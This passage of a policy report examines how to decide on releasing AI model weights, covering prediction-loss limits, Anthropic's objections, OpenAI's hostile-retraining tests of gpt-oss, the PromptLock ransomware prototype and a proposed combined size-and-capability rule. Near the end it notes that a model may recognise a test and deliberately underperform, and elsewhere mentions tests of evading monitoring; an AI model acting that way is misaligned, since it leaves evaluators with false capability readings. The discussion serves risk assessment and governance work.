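Loss figures from different developers are also hard to compare. The average depends on the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If a passage has a total negative logarithm of 3.0, its log-perplexity is 0.75 when it is split into four tokens and 0.60 when it is split into five, although the model predicted the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem, but every developer would still have to use the same test text.

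### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Prediction loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches a model to reason and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used, which compare OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

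| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Radar Digital cautions that the index scores come from different test set-ups, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is probably too large for that to explain.

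Mowshowitz notes that pre-training loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, yet OpenAI treated GPT-5.2 as High in biology under its own safety ratings. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed all the changes that made the later model more hazardous.

Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. As 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains, a developer could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost. For instance, it might train on less text of the kind that appears in the test. Compute is harder to disguise because chips and electricity use leave records.

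The third is that if only pre-training has a limit, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also replied that developers could spend the time below a limit finding better ways to train (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

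For small models, a loss limit has much the same weakness as a size limit. Within one generation, loss usually falls as models grow, so the largest model would reach the limit first. A smaller model could remain permitted and still gain dangerous skills from reasoning training or specialised fine-tuning. Loss on computer code is also a weak indicator of a model's knowledge of biology, so a limit based on code would probably treat the filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* alike.

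Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures, alongside a score for the finished model's overall capability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the figures. An overall score would have caught o3, but it does not measure danger either. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 score almost the same on Anthropic's index, yet only Opus got the stricter biology filters.

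## Deciding on open release by measured capability: gpt-oss and later proposals

Parameter count, training compute and prediction loss are all indirect measures of danger. In August 2025, OpenAI based a release decision on tests of dangerous capability instead. It published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2, after testing how dangerous malicious users could make the larger one. Both models came out on the same day, unlike the different sizes of GPT-2.

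### How dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become

OpenAI first ran its standard tests on gpt-oss-120b and found it below High capability in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. Because anyone can retrain a model with open weights, the company then asked whether an attacker could raise the model to High in biology or cybersecurity by training it further. It also asked whether the release would give the public much more biological capability than other open models already did.

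Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI tried to answer them. The team trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, and trained both not to refuse requests. It assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. It compared the two versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, and with three open rivals: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

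The table compares the biology version with human scores on the same tests.

| Biology test | Human score | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (expert consensus) | Between the two |
| Errors in published protocols | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) | Below both |
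| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

The model did well on written knowledge but fell short at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. Wallace and colleagues found that it scored one point above o3 on tacit knowledge but below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above DeepSeek R1.

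On most of the biology tests, at least one rival open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. The rivals had no extra training, so they could probably have scored higher, which means the release probably added even less. OpenAI began by comparing its model mainly with DeepSeek R1, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the work. If the comparison had been made a few weeks earlier, gpt-oss-120b would have looked like a bigger advance.

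In cybersecurity, the model was further from the threshold. The retrained version scored three points below o3 on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. Extra training hardly improved the scores. The original model had never refused these tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches too soon.

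Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far repeated attempts could take an attacker. A model tends to fail for the same reasons each time, so they adjusted the usual formula for independent attempts:

chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and an α below 1 means each extra attempt adds less than an independent one would. On the fitted curve, the model needed 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. Someone searching open-source code in private could make that many attempts, but an attacker on a live system would risk detection.

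OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the evidence and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after the extra training.

### An outside review of the method

METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method under a non-disclosure agreement that also required OpenAI to approve the review before publication. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It made 17 recommendations, limited to what OpenAI could do in 14 working days, and considered six of them urgent. OpenAI carried out five of the six and partly addressed the other, which asked for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI told METR that it had set biology thresholds in advance, but it did not share them.

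The missing criteria matter because the biology result was fairly close. METR describes o3 as near the High threshold because it had beaten expert scores on three of four biology tests. Only the test of errors in published protocols counted against a High rating, so the assessment of gpt-oss also depended heavily on that test.

It is hard for outsiders to tell where OpenAI sets the threshold for High capability. In September 2026, the company kept GPT-6 Luna at High as a precaution, although the model passed only two of the four biology tests used for that level. The retrained gpt-oss-120b had beaten the human benchmark on an earlier version of one of those tests. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the two models differently, but outsiders have no published rule to check them against.

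METR also identifies a route to misuse that the tests did not cover. A biology company might heavily retrain the model for legitimate research and publish the result, and attackers could then start from that stronger version.

### The untested smaller model

OpenAI ran its tests for High capability only on gpt-oss-120b, which Wallace and colleagues call more capable than gpt-oss-20b. The decision to release gpt-oss-20b therefore relied on that comparison.

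Most of the evidence supports that assumption. For example, the larger model did far better on toxin design and rare facts. But on OpenAI's ordinary benchmarks, the gap between the two models can shrink when both have tools. The scores here are percentages at high reasoning effort.

| Test | 120b | 20b |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions), no browsing | 16.8 | 6.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), no tools | 14.9 | 10.9 |
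| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 62.4 | 60.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), with tools | 97.9 | 98.7 |

On the expert-level exam, tools cut the larger model's lead from 4.0 points to 1.7. An attacker would use tools, so the gaps measured with tools are the relevant ones. The assumption was still safe in cybersecurity, because the larger model had failed on every simulated network, but there was less room for error in biology. Testing the smaller model too would have cost much less than the first round, since it is cheaper to train and run.

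The smaller model is also easier to misuse in secret. It runs on a laptop, so an attacker does not need to rent a server from a company that might notice.

### A ransomware prototype built on the 20B model

Three weeks after the release, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files to extort money. Infosecurity Magazine reported that PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b to write its attack code, and that ESET had not seen it in any real attack. PromptLock turned out to be a university experiment, which NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* attributes to the doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues.

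*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) compares both gpt-oss models on three kinds of machine, with ten runs per model on each. The larger model correctly identified 69% of the sensitive files and the smaller one 63%. But the larger model often refused to read the files' contents, and completed that step in only 7 of 30 runs, compared with 28 of 30 for the smaller model.

As released, the smaller model was more useful for that step of the attack. This advantage would disappear with retraining, which OpenAI had already found could bring refusals close to zero while keeping the model's abilities. The larger model would then probably be more useful.

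The prototype is consistent with OpenAI's rating. The program was already running on the victim's machine, so the experiment did not test whether either model could break in, and High requires much more than handling files on a machine the attacker controls. But the prototype illustrates that a model below High can still help a criminal.

### Stages of access and tiers of openness

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. In March 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of hostile retraining before release. Thinking Machines has since reported such tests for two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small.

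Thinking Machines tested both sizes, which OpenAI had not done. It ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. This last test was less demanding than OpenAI's because it aimed to remove refusals, not to maximise skill in biology or hacking. The company concluded that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond existing open models, and published both.

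For stronger models, Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages:

- Selected defenders use the model through a hosted service and repair weaknesses that it finds.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and vetted safety researchers study its internal workings.
- The public uses it under monitoring.
- The developer publishes the weights.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by size, so each stage brought a different model. Under this proposal, each stage changes the access to the same model, so misuse observed at one stage is direct evidence about the next. The developer can also withdraw access at any time before the last stage. Thinking Machines wants each step to depend on the evidence, so the sequence would not automatically end in open weights.

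The company has not yet said what evidence would be enough, or what finding would stop the process. GPT-2's release had the same gap. The company also sells a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in a stage that requires hosted fine-tuning. The safety argument for that stage is still sound, because a host can monitor fine-tuning.

A week before the gpt-oss release, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a related framework in *Beyond the Binary*. It would make openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Others might use it in a closed environment without access to the weights. Some future models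 might be too dangerous for any open tier.

Özcan and colleagues call size an imperfect proxy for capability. They see little sense in applying one policy to all of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, because some were about 400 times larger than others. Their main complaint is that each company sets its own standard. Anthropic put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because of biological risk, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on a general capability index. They acknowledge that a general index does not measure biological risk, but the contrast shows that one company's caution achieves little alone.

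The framework gives no numerical thresholds and leaves government institutes and specialists to set them. Its middle tier also has a practical weakness, since a single researcher could make the model permanently public by leaking the weights.

*Open Technical Problems* discusses three methods that could keep part of a model from users: splitting it so that some layers stay on the developer's server, tying it to particular hardware, and encrypting it. None is ready for this purpose. Attackers can reconstruct small hidden portions of a model, and the encryption methods work only on models with tens of millions of parameters.

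### Who keeps the largest model closed, and why

Several developers have published smaller models before, or instead of, their largest. Their stated reasons seldom involve a hazard threshold.

Meta came close to staging its releases by model size in 2026. In August it released the 30B Muse Glimmer as open source (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). In early September it released Muse Spark 1.3 without its weights and would not say whether it would release them later (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Constantin notes that the EU's exemption for open models does not cover frontier models, so opening one brings less legal relief than opening a small model.

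In October, Meta published a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). According to Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026), Meta said that the model had received extra safety training and met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. Meeting the thresholds is stronger evidence of safety than the extra training, because users can undo safety training.

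Alibaba offered Qwen 3.7 Max only through its own service, although it had long published Qwen models. Its successor, Qwen 3.8 Max, is among the open models that Reflection AI compared. The decision to keep the earlier model closed looks commercial, because concern about danger should have made a stronger successor harder to open. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Mistral had announced its Large 4 model by mid-October but had not yet published the weights. That may have been only a delay.

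OpenAI has both commercial and safety reasons for keeping its best models closed. It earns money by selling access to them, and Fortune (2025) discussed protecting intellectual property as a concern even in the gpt-oss launch. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also rated every size in its main families High in biology. Models rated High need safeguards, which users can remove from open weights, so the safety argument against publishing Sol also applies to Luna.

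Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview remains the clearest case of a developer withholding its top model because of danger. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its smaller models either, so it was deciding who could use a hosted service.

Commercial motives can also favour openness. Özcan and colleagues point out that a company may give a model away to attract developers or raise demand for its other products. A stated safety reason for withholding a model is more credible if the developer names a threshold, publishes that model's scores, and applies the same test to the sizes it releases.

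### The case for measuring capability

Testing a model can reveal dangers that its size doesn't indicate. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models might reach OpenAI's High capability rating if progress continued at the same pace. Eleven months later, OpenAI gave that rating to Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model. A rule that withheld only the largest model in the family would have let the public download Luna.

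Measuring capability also avoids withholding large models for no benefit. Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3.1 405B, and OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b fell below its High capability threshold. A size rule that blocked their release would have kept both models from researchers and businesses without preventing any measured hazard.

Capability tests can detect the effects of changes that leave the parameter count the same, such as filtered training data, specialised fine-tuning or a better scaffold. If release depends on test results, a developer that removes a dangerous ability can publish a larger model than it otherwise could, which gives it a reason to invest in ways of removing such abilities.

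### Why tests are not enough alone

Tests give only a lower bound on capability. If a better scaffold later raises an open model's score, repeating the test can show that the release was a mistake but cannot reverse it.

Tests also become less useful over time. By the time of gpt-oss, OpenAI had stopped reporting results on high-school hacking challenges because they were too easy, and it built a new laboratory test from protocols that were not available online. Each replacement makes it harder to compare new models with old ones.

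A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which can affect its capability score but not its parameter count. Thinking Machines had the evaluation group Apollo Research check Inkling for this. Retraining a model to comply removes ordinary refusals, but the model could still score below its ability by underperforming in some less obvious way.

Thorough testing is expensive as well. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates to set the human benchmark for one laboratory test and 12 for another. *Open Technical Problems* adds that nobody can try every way of modifying a model, since even ordinary fine-tuning involves many choices of data and settings. A small company may be unable to afford this kind of testing, and platforms such as Hugging Face host far too many models to test each one this way.

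Comparing a model only with open rivals can also let risk build up over successive releases. Suppose a hazard threshold is 50, the best open model scores 40, and each developer may publish a model up to four points better than the best one already open. Successive releases could score 44, 48 and 52, and the third would cross the threshold although no single step was large. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend considering absolute as well as added risk.

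Parameter count is known before training begins. Within a family, it usually predicts which model will score highest, so developers can use it to decide which model to test first. A high count also limited who could run a model, but that protection is weakening. Meta says that Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, runs on high-end Apple desktop computers.

### A rule that combines size and measurement

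A developer could use size to decide the order of testing and measured capability to decide what to release. The rule would have four steps:

1. Test the largest model thoroughly, including after hostile retraining and with search and good scaffolds.
2. If it is below the threshold by a set margin, run quick tests on the smaller models. If none of them scores higher than the largest, release the whole family.
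3. If the largest model fails, or a quick test reverses the order, test every size as thoroughly as the largest.
4. Release only the sizes that are below the threshold by the same margin.

The margin has to cover errors in measurement and later improvements by outsiders. Take an invented test with 150 questions and a threshold of 50%. Near the threshold, the standard error is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 150) ≈ 0.041, or about 4 points

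Two standard errors come to about 8 points. Allow another 10 points for better scaffolds, roughly what the UK AI Security Institute gained in two weeks on one model. The highest score at which the developer may publish weights is then:

50 − 8 − 10 = 32

The next table applies this limit to three generations of an invented family. It also shows which sizes the developer would release under two simpler rules, one that always withholds the largest model and one that releases any model scoring below 50.

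| Generation | 300B score | 40B score | 10B score | Withhold only the largest | Release anything below 50 | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | quick tests only | quick tests only | 40B, 10B | all three | all three |
| Second | 58 | 41 | 27 | 40B, 10B | 40B, 10B | 10B |
| Third | 74 | 57 | 43 | 40B, 10B | 10B | none |

In the first generation, withholding the largest model would achieve nothing. In the second, the 40B model is below the threshold when tested, so both simpler rules allow its release. A scaffold that added ten points would then raise its score from 41 to 51, and the developer could not recall the model. In the third generation, the size rule would release a 40B model that has already failed the test. Only the combined rule would also hold back the 10B model, which scores seven points below the threshold.

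The quick tests in the second step are necessary because the ordering claim has exceptions. The first-generation 300B model scores 8 points below the limit of 32, so a smaller model would have to beat it by more than 8 points for the release to be a mistake. Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro by 22 points on toxin design, and GPT-5.6 Luna beat Sol by about 10 on one kind of web flaw. Reversals that large are uncommon, and a quick test on the same hazard should usually reveal them.

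The rule saves less work as models improve, and almost none once the largest model regularly exceeds the threshold. The developer needs one thorough round of testing in the first generation and three in each later generation, seven in total instead of nine.

By this standard, OpenAI's gpt-oss decision was sound in cybersecurity but less so in biology. The company tested the larger model after hostile retraining, as the first step requires. But it stated no margin, and a model about level with o3 was probably not far below the High threshold. It also published no hazard tests of the 20B model.

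The weakest part of the rule is the ten-point allowance for later progress, which is a guess, and open weights remain available for years. If outsiders eventually added 25 points to the second-generation 10B model, it would score 52. The developer could improve the estimate through staged access: hosting the model for some months, letting vetted users fine-tune it and build scaffolds, and measuring how much they raise its score before publishing the weights. The measured gain would still be a lower bound, but it would come from many more people than the developer's own test team.

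A developer also has some reason to release the 40B model if a rival has already published one that scores 45, since attackers would use the better model. But if every developer followed this reasoning, the least cautious one would set the standard for all. A company can apply the combined rule to its own family, but it can't prevent that outcome unless its rivals accept the same thresholds.
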